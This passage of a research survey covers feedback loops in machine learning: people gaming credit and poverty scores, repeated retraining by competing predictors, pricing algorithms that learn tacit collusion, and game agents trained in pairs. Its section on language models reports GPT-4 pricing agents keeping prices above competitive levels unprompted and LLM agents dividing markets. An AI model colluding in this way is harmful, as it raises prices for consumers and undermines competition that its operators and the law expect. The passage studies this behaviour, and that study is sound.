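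These are worst cases, and a real lender's problem may be much easier. Aiming for the optimal model does not avoid the difficulty either. In strategic classification, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that it is hard even to find a rule that cannot be improved by changing a single decision.

### Phone users in Nairobi

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight also measured how real people respond to a score. They built an app that imitated lending apps by recording how people used their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had a loan from a lending app. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid cash instead. The study enrolled 1,557 smartphone owners at a research centre in Nairobi.

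In the first phase, the app randomly assigned each participant a new "challenge" every week. Some participants got a flat payment, and others earned money for one behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for every text message they sent in the evening. On average, each US cent offered per text led participants to send 24.5 more texts a week, while each cent offered per person called during working hours led them to call only 0.5 more people. Participants at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th, and this kind of difference makes gaming harmful to accuracy.

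In the second phase, the challenges offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. The app used an ordinary linear rule for some participants and a rule fitted to account for gaming for others. According to the 2026 appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, participants in the transparent groups saw the exact formula and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn. The rest knew only what the app was predicting.

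Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report that transparency reduced the performance of the ordinary rules by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and that of the rules that anticipated gaming by 9.3% (standard error 4.2). Anticipating gaming therefore prevented more than half of the loss, though the exact share is uncertain. The rules for income and intelligence were weak to begin with, because twelve measures of phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in either.

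Random assignment makes this strong evidence that people respond to a score and that a lender can partly predict how. The responses were also clearly gaming, since an app would make hardly anyone richer or more intelligent within a week. But the experiment covers only one round of responses to each rule. The researchers did not refit a rule to the gamed data and send it out again. They also limited learning between weeks by ensuring that nobody who had seen the formula for an outcome later faced a hidden rule for it. Their cost estimates can suggest whether repeated retraining would have settled, but the experiment did not test this.

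### Colombia's poverty score

In the early 1990s, Colombia began using a census of the poor to decide which households qualified for social programmes, including health insurance. Interviewers recorded each household's living conditions, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty score. A household was eligible if its score fell on the poor side of a fixed threshold.

Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, describe two stages of manipulation. At first, some local politicians timed the interviews around elections. Later, when local officials received the formula, the number of households jumped sharply exactly at the eligibility threshold. An earlier version of the paper reports that some households had their scores lowered. The jump was larger where the race for mayor was closer. Camacho and Conover estimate that the manipulation amounted to 7% of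 the national health and social security budget, a figure Björkegren and colleagues cite.

The evidence only partly fits strategic classification. In that model, each applicant weighs their own costs and benefits, but here politicians and officials also responded to the score. An official who can alter records faces very different costs from a household that has to hide a television, and may change many scores at once.

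The two stages also raise a problem for performative prediction, which assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. In Colombia, the scores changed after officials learned the formula. In the Kenyan experiment, the same rule produced different behaviour depending on whether people could see it. A lender that estimated its applicants' sensitivity while its score was secret could therefore be far too optimistic about retraining after a leak.

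Unlike the Kenyan experiment, the Colombian study follows people with real benefits at stake over several years, long enough for their methods to change. It had no random assignment, so something else could in principle have changed when officials received the formula, though few other explanations would put the jump exactly at the threshold. The records also lack the true scores of households whose scores someone had altered. The study covers responses to only one formula, so it cannot show whether a refitted formula would have reduced the manipulation or only moved the jump to a new threshold.

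## Several predictors that retrain on data they shape together

Drivers in a town usually use several navigation services, and borrowers usually go to several lenders. The data each provider collects therefore depend on what all the providers do. If one navigation service sends its users down a side street, travel times there change for everyone, and the other services refit their models to the new times.

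Narang, Faulkner and colleagues extended the one-lender framework of Perdomo and colleagues to this setting in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022). Their evidence, like that of the later studies below, consists of theorems and simulations. A few simulations start from real data, but none of these studies followed real competing services as they retrained.

### The joint best response

Let wᵢ be learner i's model and w the list of all the models in use. Learner i's data come from a distribution Dᵢ(w), which depends on the whole list. Its best response is the model with the lowest average loss on those data:

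Bᵢ(w) = argmin_u E_{z ~ Dᵢ(w)} [ ℓᵢ(u; z) ]

In repeated retraining, all the learners refit at the same time, so their list of models changes from w to B(w) = (B₁(w), …, Bₙ(w)). A performatively stable equilibrium is a fixed point of this map, w = B(w), where refitting gives each learner the model it already had.

At such a point, each learner still ignores how its own model affects its data. Narang and colleagues contrast this point with a Nash equilibrium, in which each learner accounts for that effect. The two usually differ, for the same reason that stable and optimal models differ for a single lender.

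They also give a condition for retraining to converge. Let rᵢ be the factor εβ/γ from the one-lender case, where the sensitivity ε now measures how learner i's data respond to the whole list of models. Retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium if

√(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²) < 1

This test is safe but crude. Suppose four lenders each operate in a separate country, with a factor of 0.5 each. Nothing connects them, and each would converge easily by itself, but they fail the test because the square root comes to exactly 1.

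### Simulated ride fares in Boston

Narang and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated market with two ride-share platforms, using records of Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. Each platform set fares at eleven locations, and demand for its rides depended on its own fares and its competitor's. The researchers took the base level of demand from the records, but they assumed that a 50% increase in price cuts demand by 75%.

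Measured by revenue minus a small penalty on fare changes, the Nash equilibrium achieved 89.9% of what the two platforms could achieve with the best joint fares, and the stable equilibrium achieved 82.9%. In this market, platforms that ignored their own effect on demand therefore did moderately worse, by 7 percentage points.

They also simulated platforms that ignored some of the effects of fares. When at least one platform ignored only its competitor's effect on demand, both earned less than at the Nash equilibrium. When one ignored the effects of all fares, including its own, a competitor that took them into account could earn more than at the Nash equilibrium.

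Small-step versions of retraining approached the stable equilibrium at the rate the theory predicts, both in these markets and in a synthetic prediction task. The runs confirm the theorems in markets that meet the theorems' conditions, but do not show whether real platforms meet them.

### A matrix of influences

The older test combines all the learners' sensitivities into one number, so it doesn't show which learners affect which others. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a separate number for each pair of learners.

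Suppose the list of models changes from w to w′. Let aᵢⱼ be the most that the slope of learner i's loss can change per unit of change in learner j's model. As in the one-lender case, the lowest point of the loss then moves by at most the change in slope divided by the minimum curvature (γ there, μᵢ here):

‖Bᵢ(w) − Bᵢ(w′)‖ ≤ Σⱼ Γᵢⱼ × ‖wⱼ − w′ⱼ‖, where Γᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / μᵢ

The numbers Γᵢⱼ form the reflexivity matrix. Row i lists how strongly each learner can move learner i, and the diagonal contains each learner's effect on itself.

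Let d be the list of the learners' distances from a stable equilibrium. After one round of retraining, the distances are at most Γd, after two rounds at most Γ²d, and so on. The powers of Γ shrink to zero if its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that in this case there is exactly one stable equilibrium and retraining approaches it at a geometric rate from any starting point. With one learner, Γ is a single number and the condition is the same as for a single lender. For Cournot's firms with linear demand, every entry off the diagonal is 1/2, so the spectral radius is the familiar (n − 1)/2.

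The comparison with the older test uses learners in a ring, where each one affects only the next. With four learners and a strength of 0.8, a change of 1 in the first learner's model changes the second's by 0.8, the third's by 0.64, the fourth's by 0.51 and then the first's by 0.41. The spectral radius is 0.8, so the matrix test guarantees that retraining converges. The older test gives √(4 × 0.8²) = 1.6, which is above the threshold of 1, so it can't guarantee convergence. It works only for strengths below 0.5 in a ring of four learners, and below 0.1 in a ring of a hundred.

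Even when the spectral radius is below one, learners can move further from equilibrium before they approach it. This happened in a simulation by Mahrous and Di Pietro with 100 learners and a spectral radius of 0.5. The learners formed a hierarchy in which each responded only to itself and to the learners above it.

### A fourth lender

Suppose there are several lenders, and many borrowers have loans from more than one of them. As before, each lender predicts the average loss per loan and charges more when it predicts a higher loss. Higher charges at one lender leave borrowers with less money to repay the others. Say each lender's average loss is $10 plus 0.4 times the sum of the other lenders' predictions.

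Each learner then moves each of the others by 0.4, and the spectral radius is 0.4 × (n − 1). With three lenders it is 0.8, and their predictions settle at $50 each. With four it is 1.2. The table shows what happens if a fourth lender joins after the first three have settled. The new lender fits its first model to the losses their pricing produces, then refits at the same time as the others.

| Round | The three predict | Their actual loss | The fourth predicts | Its actual loss |
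|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 50 | 78 | 70 | 70 |
| 1st refit | 78 | 100.4 | 70 | 103.6 |
| 2nd refit | 100.4 | 131.8 | 103.6 | 130.5 |
| 3rd refit | 131.8 | 167.6 | 130.5 | 168.1 |

The newcomer's first prediction is exactly right, but the predictions of the three established lenders, whose models had been perfect, are now $28 too low. Before long, every prediction is too low, and the error grows by about a fifth each round. The predictions rise until something outside the model, such as the size of the loans, stops them.

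No lender has changed its method. In this market, a lender's predictions don't affect its own losses, so no lender could have found the problem by checking for such an effect.

Four lenders with influences of 0.4 do not always diverge, because the matrix contains the size of each influence but not its direction. Suppose that in every pair, a higher prediction by the first lender raises the second's losses, while a higher prediction by the second lowers the first's. The influences then partly cancel, and all four settle. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore caution that failing the test does not prove instability.

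Smaller steps would not make the four lenders converge, although they do make Cournot's firms converge. The firms overshoot, whereas the lenders' shared error keeps growing in the same direction. If each lender moves only a fraction k of the way to its new fit, the error is multiplied by 1 + 0.2k each round, so it grows for every positive k. Retraining in turn does not make the lenders converge either.

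Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest a penalty that pulls each model towards a fixed reference value, which shrinks the entries of the matrix. As with a single lender, the predictions may then settle at the wrong values. A penalty that reduces each fitted prediction by a third lets the four lenders' predictions settle, but at $33.33 when the actual loss is $50.

It is hard to tell in advance which side of the threshold a real market is on. Each entry in the matrix describes how one lender's fit would change if another lender used a different model, and past records do not show this directly. In a recession, for example, all lenders' losses and predictions rise together even if no lender affects another. Mahrous and Di Pietro did not estimate a matrix for any real market.

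If the entries are known and the radius is below one, small fitting errors have a limited effect on the predictions. For the three lenders, if every refit misses the best response by up to $1, the predictions end up within $5 of equilibrium. If the radius were 0.99, the bound would be $100.

### A lower bound on losses above the threshold

Plain retraining may fail above one, but a more sophisticated method might succeed. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that in some constructed examples, every method incurs at least a certain loss in the early rounds.

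One such example has four learners. Each learner's outcome is 0.275 times the sum of all four predictions, plus a hidden constant, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 18. The constant is either +1 for everyone or −1 for everyone. The spectral radius is 1.1. The stable prediction is −10 if the constant is +1, and +10 if it is −1.

Only the sign of the constant is unknown to the learners. The data are so noisy that five rounds are not enough to determine the sign reliably, even for someone who sees all four outcomes. A learner that guesses the wrong sign makes predictions that do not fit the outcomes those predictions produce. If the loss is half the squared error, the four learners' combined loss per round, averaged over the two signs, is at least 0.75 higher than at equilibrium. The total excess loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

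If the radius exceeds one by ε, the proof covers at most 1/(2ε) rounds, which is only five rounds in this example. At a radius of 1.01 it covers fifty, but the construction then has even more noise. The minimum loss is tiny compared with the loss from noise, which is 640 per round for the four learners together. If the learners always predicted zero, their extra loss would be only 2 per round.

The result does not require the feedback. With the factor of 0.275 set to zero and the noise unchanged, the proof gives the same minimum of 0.75 over the same five rounds, because the learners still can't identify the sign. The convergence theorem, by contrast, assumes that each learner finds its best response exactly, without noise. Mahrous and Di Pietro acknowledge this difference and do not claim that every system above the threshold is impossible to learn, but they still overstate the result when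 they call the threshold a phase transition. The threshold marks where the guarantee for plain retraining ends, but the lower bound does not show that learning itself becomes harder there.

### Chaos from aggressive updates

Learners that fail to settle can behave chaotically instead of diverging or alternating between two values. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro, Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu proved in 2023 that learners using certain update rules reach a stable outcome when they update cautiously but show Li–Yorke chaos when they update aggressively. In this kind of chaos, some runs from different starting points endlessly come close together and separate again.

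An example shows how the size of the updates can matter. Suppose several navigation services all predict that a road will take p minutes. Drivers avoid the road if the prediction is high, so the trip takes 15 − p/2 minutes. A prediction of 10 is stable, and ordinary retraining converges to it.

Now suppose the services instead multiply their prediction by e^(0.2 × error) after each round, where the error is the actual time minus the predicted time. If the prediction starts at 5 minutes, it jumps to 22.4, falls to 0.5 and continues to change erratically. A second run that starts at 5.1 minutes soon separates from the first, and after seven updates one prediction is 2.2 minutes and the other 5.9. If the services replace 0.2 with a third of that value, while the road and the drivers stay the same, both runs reach almost exactly 10 minutes after three updates.

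The theorem by Piliouras and Yu concerns the long-run behaviour of particular update rules. It does not show that real services use such rules or update aggressively enough to produce chaos.

### No-regret learning and mixtures of past models

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that learners can achieve a weaker form of stability no matter how strongly they affect one another. The paper considers a mixture of all the models used so far instead of seeking a single stable model for each learner.

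A learner's regret is its total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best single model it could have used throughout. A method is no-regret if the regret per round approaches zero, whatever the data. In the earlier example, where the outcome always goes against the prediction, a learner that refits only to the latest round has a squared error of 1 every time. A constant prediction of one half would have had an error of 1/4 on the same outcomes, so the regret stays at 3/4 per round. If the learner refits to all past rounds instead, it predicts 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and so on, approaching one half, and the regret per round goes to zero.

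Farina and Perdomo prove that if every learner uses a no-regret method and losses are bounded, a uniform mixture of the past rounds is approximately stable. To use the mixture, the learners pick one past round at random and all use their models from that round. On the data this produces, switching to one fixed model would lower a learner's average loss by at most its regret per round.

The proof starts from the fact that each learner's expected loss under the mixture equals its average loss over past rounds, apart from sampling noise, which averages out. The no-regret property guarantees that no fixed model would have done much better on the same data. This argument holds regardless of how strongly the data react to the models or how many learners there are, whereas the older test becomes harder to pass with each additional learner. The hardness results of Anagnostides and colleagues don't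 apply to the mixture because they concern the search for a single stable model.

The guarantee does not ensure that predictions settle or become accurate, as the four lenders show. If they refit to all the data so far, their predictions still rise without settling, but take about 1,000 rounds to reach a level that plain retraining reaches in eight. By then each lender predicts a loss of $167 and the actual loss is $210. Yet the mixture is almost stable, because the best single prediction for the whole history would have lowered the average squared error by less than 1%. Stability is measured only against fixed predictions, so the mixture can be almost stable even though every prediction was too low.

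The mixture also requires the lenders to coordinate. If each lender picked a past round independently, the combination of models could be one that had never been in use, and the guarantee would not cover it. A lender that uses its latest model has no guarantee either. Even a stable solution can have a high loss. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier work with examples in which the stable solution has the highest possible performative risk.

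They think their result explains why common learning methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. This is right for the mixture, but the models in use can still drift, as the lenders' models do.

### Users who move to the service that suits them best

The models so far have changed how people behave, but models can also change which people use a service. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies users who move towards whichever service predicts most accurately for them, while each service refits its model to its current users. The users fall into groups, and each group's data never change.

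In this setting, the average error over all users never rises when users move to a more accurate service or when a service refits to its current users, which rules out runaway feedback. The average error therefore plays the same role as the potential function for Cournot's firms when they move one at a time.

The services also specialise. Suppose a group splits equally between two services that suit it equally well but not perfectly. If a few members switch, the service they join gets more of the group's data and retrains to suit the group better, which attracts more members. Dean and colleagues prove that in a stable outcome each group uses a single service, except in the fragile case where several services suit the same group perfectly.

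Specialisation can settle on a poor arrangement. Dean and colleagues give an example with three groups of users and two services. Two groups contain 45% of users each and the third contains 10%. Their ideal models are 0, 1 and 5, and the error is the squared distance from the ideal.

| Arrangement | Models | Average error | Error for the smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two large groups share a service | 0.5 and 5 | 0.225 | 0 |
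| The second and third groups share a service | 0 and 1.73 | 1.309 | 10.7 |

Both arrangements are stable because no group would gain by switching, but the average error is almost six times as high in the second. Finding the best arrangement is in general as hard as a clustering problem with no known efficient method, so users and services that only respond to present conditions cannot be expected to find it.

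Even the better arrangement leaves the services poorly prepared for a change. The service with the two large groups no longer has any users from the third. If the other service closes, the third group moves to this one, where the model's error for them is 20.25. Had the service trained on all three groups, its model would have been 0.95 and the third group's error 16.4. Testing the service on its current users could not reveal this weakness.

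Dean and colleagues also simulated three services predicting commuting times for six racial groups in California. They used 2018 census data for the commutes but assumed how people would switch services. The groups ranged from 1.2% to 61% of the population. Each began almost evenly divided among the services and ended up at a single service. The average error over everyone fell throughout, though some groups' error rose at times. In another simulation, with 50 artificial groups, adding services reduced the average error but left some groups worse off.

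The reassuring result about average error assumes that users and services both want accurate predictions. That is plausible for navigation, where a driver gains nothing from a wrong travel time. But a loan applicant may prefer the lender that most underestimates their risk. Each lender would then attract the borrowers whose risk it most underestimates, and the average error could rise instead of falling as borrowers switch lenders.

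## Pricing algorithms that learn against one another

The lenders retrain without considering how the others will react. Software that sets prices by reinforcement learning can take such reactions into account, and may learn to collude as a result. To economists, collusion requires both high prices and a scheme that rewards firms for keeping prices high and punishes those that cut them. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover algorithms that learn such a scheme by trial and error without communicating.

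### Price competition in a single round

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [ e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1 ]

and earns (p₁ − 1) × q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. The formula gives these profits:

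| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |
| 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.368 | 0.118 |

The best response to a price of 1.47 is also 1.47, so the first row is the competitive equilibrium. A monopolist owning both firms would choose the price in the second row, which gives the highest combined profit. That price is not an equilibrium of a single round, because the best response to 1.92 is 1.66.

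### Why a high price can be a best response

The calculation changes if the firms compete again in later periods. Suppose a firm values profit in the next period at δ = 0.95 times the same profit today, as in the simulation. Cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.66 raises its profit by about 0.07 now. If the cut leads to just one period of competitive prices, the firm loses 0.95 × (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.11, so it does better to keep its price at 1.92.

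A high price is therefore a best response to a rival that charges a high price and punishes cuts, but only if the firms remember past prices and care enough about future profits. Even permanent punishment would not deter a firm with a discount factor δ below about 0.4 from cutting its price.

### Q-learning against a rival that also learns

The algorithms in the simulation use Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. Here the state is the pair of prices from the last period and the action is the next price. The entry estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and choosing as well as possible afterwards. After each period, the algorithm corrects the one entry it has just used:

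new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ profit + δ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

The learning rate α sets the weight given to the latest experience, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the prices a′ available in that state. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest entry. Sometimes it explores by picking a price at random, because otherwise it might never discover a better one.

Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that, under certain conditions, a Q-learner finds the optimal policy. As with other single-agent methods, this guarantee lapses when the rival also learns, because the table's entries then have no fixed correct values. Suppose only the prices 1.92 and 1.47 are available and both firms charged 1.92 last time. The correct entries depend on what the rival does:

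| Rival's policy | Correct entry for 1.92 | Correct entry for 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge 1.92 | 7.33 | 7.36 |
| Copy the other firm's last price | 6.75 | 6.57 |

The low price is better against the first rival and the high price against the second. If the rival switches from one policy to the other, the algorithm's table still contains estimates for the old policy. The rival's table becomes outdated in the same way when the algorithm changes its own policy. No general theorem guarantees that the two will settle, or that they will reach an equilibrium if they do.

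### What the algorithms learned

Calvano and colleagues therefore ran the simulation and checked the results. Each algorithm could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price. Its table had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices under each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices. The probability that it chose a price at random started at 100% and declined as e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods elapsed. In the experiment they analyse most closely, β was 0.000004, so the algorithms still chose at random about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods. A run counted as settled once neither algorithm had changed its preferred price for any pair of last prices for 100,000 periods. Nearly all runs settled, typically after hundreds of thousands of periods or more.

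To measure the outcome, they used an index of profit:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit index is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits. Over a grid of 10,000 combinations of α and β, with 1,000 runs for each, the average index ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%. The algorithms kept their prices constant in 64% of the runs and cycled through two or more price pairs in the rest.

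High profits could simply mean that the algorithms had failed to learn. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners competing on output produced less than the competitive amount even without memory, which they would have needed to punish one another. Calvano and colleagues tested for failed learning by computing the best response to each algorithm's final policy. In about half the runs of the main experiment, both algorithms were playing exact best responses in the states they visited. The average loss from not playing a best response was only 0.2%. Algorithms without memory earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. With memory but δ = 0.35, the index was 16%, and up to 12 points of that could come from the spacing of the available prices.

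The result weakened but persisted with more firms. The index was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random, and many price cuts became profitable.

### A forced price cut

Once the algorithms had settled on their prices, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other responded in the next period by cutting its own price, in one example from 1.78 to about 1.54. The two then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level within five to seven periods. Cutting to the price with the highest immediate profit was unprofitable overall in more than 95% of cases.

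After a small forced price cut, both algorithms charged even less in the following period. This further drop makes sense as a punishment, and would be unlikely if the algorithms were merely drifting back to their earlier prices. The punishments were not perfectly rational, because the algorithms rarely played exact best responses to each other in states they did not normally visit.

A related dispute concerns how the algorithms explore. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied pricing algorithms that, like these, update only the entry for the price they charged. Replying in *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues point out that those algorithms explored mechanically, and argue that algorithms that explore at random learn genuine collusion.

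### Rivals from other training runs

By the end of training, most pairs of algorithms visit only one or two of the 225 states. If a firm trains its algorithm offline and then deploys it, the algorithm will face a rival it did not train against, and may reach many other states as a result.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) tested this in nearly the same market, with eight levels of production cost. In training, the average index was between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on cost. They then stopped all learning and matched algorithms from separate runs that had identical costs and differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the computer's random choices. The average index fell to about zero in the first 1,000 rounds and did not recover however long the algorithms played. When the rival came from a market with different costs, the index was 72%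 lower on average than in training.

They call the outcome Nash play, but average profits can match the competitive level even when some pairs don't charge competitive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) reports a similar test with 12 pairs, in which most newly matched algorithms earned less than they would have at competitive prices.

The algorithms fail because there are many ways to punish a price cut and return to high prices, and each pair learns its own, much as self-play agents develop private codes in cooperative games. Luo and colleagues illustrate this with two simple rules. Suppose two algorithms trained together both use win-stay, lose-shift, which charges the high price if the two prices were equal last time and the low price otherwise. If one cuts its price, both charge the low price once and then return to the high one. In another pair,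 one algorithm uses tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last price, while its partner always charges the high price. This pair also returns to high prices, whatever the previous prices were.

Now take one algorithm from each pair, and suppose that tit-for-tat happens to start with the low price:

| Round | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Low |
| 2 | Low | High |
| 3 | Low | Low |
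| 4 | High | Low |

Round 4 is the same as round 1, so the cycle repeats forever. With prices of 1.92 and 1.47, each algorithm earns 0.236 on average, which is an index of 12%. In training, both had an index of 100% with their own partners.

### Learning after deployment

If the algorithms keep learning, they can restore the high prices. Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms from different runs and let them update their tables but not explore. The index fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again. The new pairs settled somewhat below the original level, in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that further updating brought back fairly high profits.

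Retraining adapts the algorithms to the new rival but does not prepare them for the next one. Eschenbaum and Zahn report in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, an earlier version of the study, that retraining restores collusion only in the current environment, even after the algorithms have learned in several environments one after another.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also tried letting each algorithm see only its own last price. In markets with higher costs, these algorithms still learned to charge high prices, and they earned almost the same against unfamiliar rivals of the same kind as in training. But a fixed policy that never sees its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so it can't deter a rival from undercutting it. The high prices therefore aren't collusion in the economists' sense, and a rival that learns can exploit them.

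### How long the learning takes

Critics argue that algorithms like these learn far too slowly to matter. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed 850,000 periods on average to learn at one setting in the middle of the grid they tested. For an Amazon seller that updates its price every 15 minutes, that is about 24 years. Exploration is also expensive, because the firm would charge random prices for much of that time.

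Calvano and colleagues respond that profits start to rise long before the algorithms settle, and that firms can do much of the training offline. The experiments with new rivals only partly support this, because offline training shortens the learning but doesn't eliminate it. Luo and colleagues estimate that the recovery in earlier studies took roughly 40,000 rounds, which is about 14 months if prices update every 15 minutes. Financial markets, where prices change much faster, could complete that many rounds in days or even hours, although the simulated market is not a model of them. Algorithms that update many entries at once may also learn faster than the simple ones in these studies.

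### Letting the firms choose their algorithms

Another objection is that most simulations give both firms the same algorithm with the same settings. Real competitors choose their algorithms separately, and matching settings could itself be a form of coordination. A firm might also do better with an algorithm that exploits a colluding rival.

Luo and colleagues therefore treated the choice of algorithm as a game, which they call a meta-game. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and sorted the resulting 1,000 policies by how much they earned with their training partner and against a best-responding opponent. "Colluding" policies did well with their partner but were easy to exploit. "Robustly colluding" policies did well in both tests, and "less colluding" ones earned little with their partner. A firm chose from ten options, each combining one of these groups, or a random starting table, with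 a learning rate for use in the market.

The researchers then let policies from separate training runs play each other for 10,000 rounds, or about three and a half months with updates every 15 minutes. They used the profits to work out which options are best responses to each other.

| Production costs | Rounds | Choices in equilibrium | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 10,000 | Both choose colluding policies that learn fast | Index of about 70% |
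| 1 and 1 | 10,000 | Both mix colluding and robustly colluding policies | Index of about 50% |
| 1 and 1 | 3,000 | Mostly robustly colluding policies that learn slowly | Average profits imply an index of about 20% |
| 1 and 0.8 | 10,000 | The cheaper producer mostly chooses less colluding policies | Collusion does not last |

So collusion can survive when firms choose their algorithms in their own interest, and it can emerge within months. The algorithms reach the 70% in the first row only after some learning. Their average profit over all 10,000 rounds corresponds to an index of about 50%.

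The result depends heavily on the conditions. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 76% even when one firm's costs were half the other's, but their firms could not choose a more aggressive algorithm. In the meta-game, a cost difference of 20% is enough to end collusion, because the lower-cost firm gains more by undercutting. Collusion also declined when the algorithms started with lower estimates of future profits, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a belief that the rival is unlikely to cooperate. When firms could choose from a finer set of learning rates, the equilibrium shifted to policies that colluded robustly, with an index of about 40%.

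The study weakens the objection about shared design but does not remove it. The firms choose separately, but they all start from policies trained by the same method on the correct model of the market, and they know each other's costs. Luo and colleagues also tested UCB, a learning method that favours rarely tried actions. UCB policies colluded more with one another than the Q-learners did, but an untrained Q-learner was a best response to most of them. A firm that expected its rivals to use UCB would therefore have a reason to choose something else.

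### Language models that set prices

Language models do not need hundreds of thousands of rounds, because they start with considerable knowledge of markets. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in a market modelled on the one above. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the prompt included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

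Luo and colleagues could not repeat this experiment because the original models were no longer available. They instead gave a similar prompt to GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and several of Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models, and found no collusion from most starting prices. GPT-5 nano nearly always went straight to the competitive price. Their experiment also differed from the original in that agents could choose among only four prices and the starting prices were random. Even so, it shows that a finding about one model may not hold for its successors.

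The history given to GPT-5 mini agents made a large difference to their pricing. The researchers gave some agents a record of earlier games against either a robustly colluding Q-learner or tit-for-tat. The tit-for-tat group also received a hint to predict the other agent's strategy and respond to it. In 50-round games, both kinds of agent earned close to monopoly profits, whether they played their own kind or each other. Each was also a best response to itself among the six kinds of agent compared. The agents shown tit-for-tat games could sometimes restore high prices after a long stretch of competitive ones by repeatedly offering a high price. Agents with no history and no hint charged the competitive price unless the game started with high prices.

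The history in a language model's prompt therefore plays the same role as a Q-learner's Q-table. Testing the model with an empty prompt would miss this behaviour, just as the models' first choices in the naming game did not reveal their collective bias.

Besides keeping prices high, firms can collude by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin and colleagues (2025) let each language model choose how to split its production between several products, and the models came to dominate different ones. Firms can also specialise without colluding, for example because their costs differ, so a divided market is weaker evidence of collusion than rivals punishing a price cut.

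### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effects in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They did not know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them and how quickly it reacted to a competitor. They classified a station as an adopter if it changed abruptly in several of these ways at about the same time.

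Profit margins rose after adoption only at stations with competitors nearby. In areas with two stations, margins did not change if just one adopted the software. If both did, their margins rose by 28%, according to the 2020 working paper. Better demand forecasts do not easily explain this pattern, because they should also have helped stations without competitors and those that adopted alone. In the working paper, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted, which would fit a slow process of learning.

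Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't, and Assad and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters. They could not inspect the algorithms, so they could not tell what the software was doing. The two stations' algorithms may have learned to punish each other's price cuts, or the stations may have bought similar software designed to avoid price wars. In the second case, the high margins would come from the shared design that critics of the simulations point to, and replacing one station's software could lower them.

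## Game-playing agents trained against a growing set of opponents

Pricing algorithms from separate training runs failed to keep prices high when researchers paired them, and game-playing agents have a similar problem. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues measured how much worse agents do against others they did not train with. As a remedy, they proposed training each new policy against a mixture of earlier ones.

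### How much agents depend on their training partners

The agents played in pairs in small grid worlds. In laser tag, an agent sees only the part of the map around it and scores a point each time it hits the other agent twice with a beam of light. Each agent learned independently, treating the other as part of its environment. Lanctot and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, then paired the first agent from each run with the second agent from every run, including its own.

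The combined scores of all these pairs form a joint-policy correlation matrix. The diagonal contains the pairs that trained together. If D is the average score on the diagonal and O the average off it, the proportional loss is

R = (D − O) / D

| Game | Trained together | Separate runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
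| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
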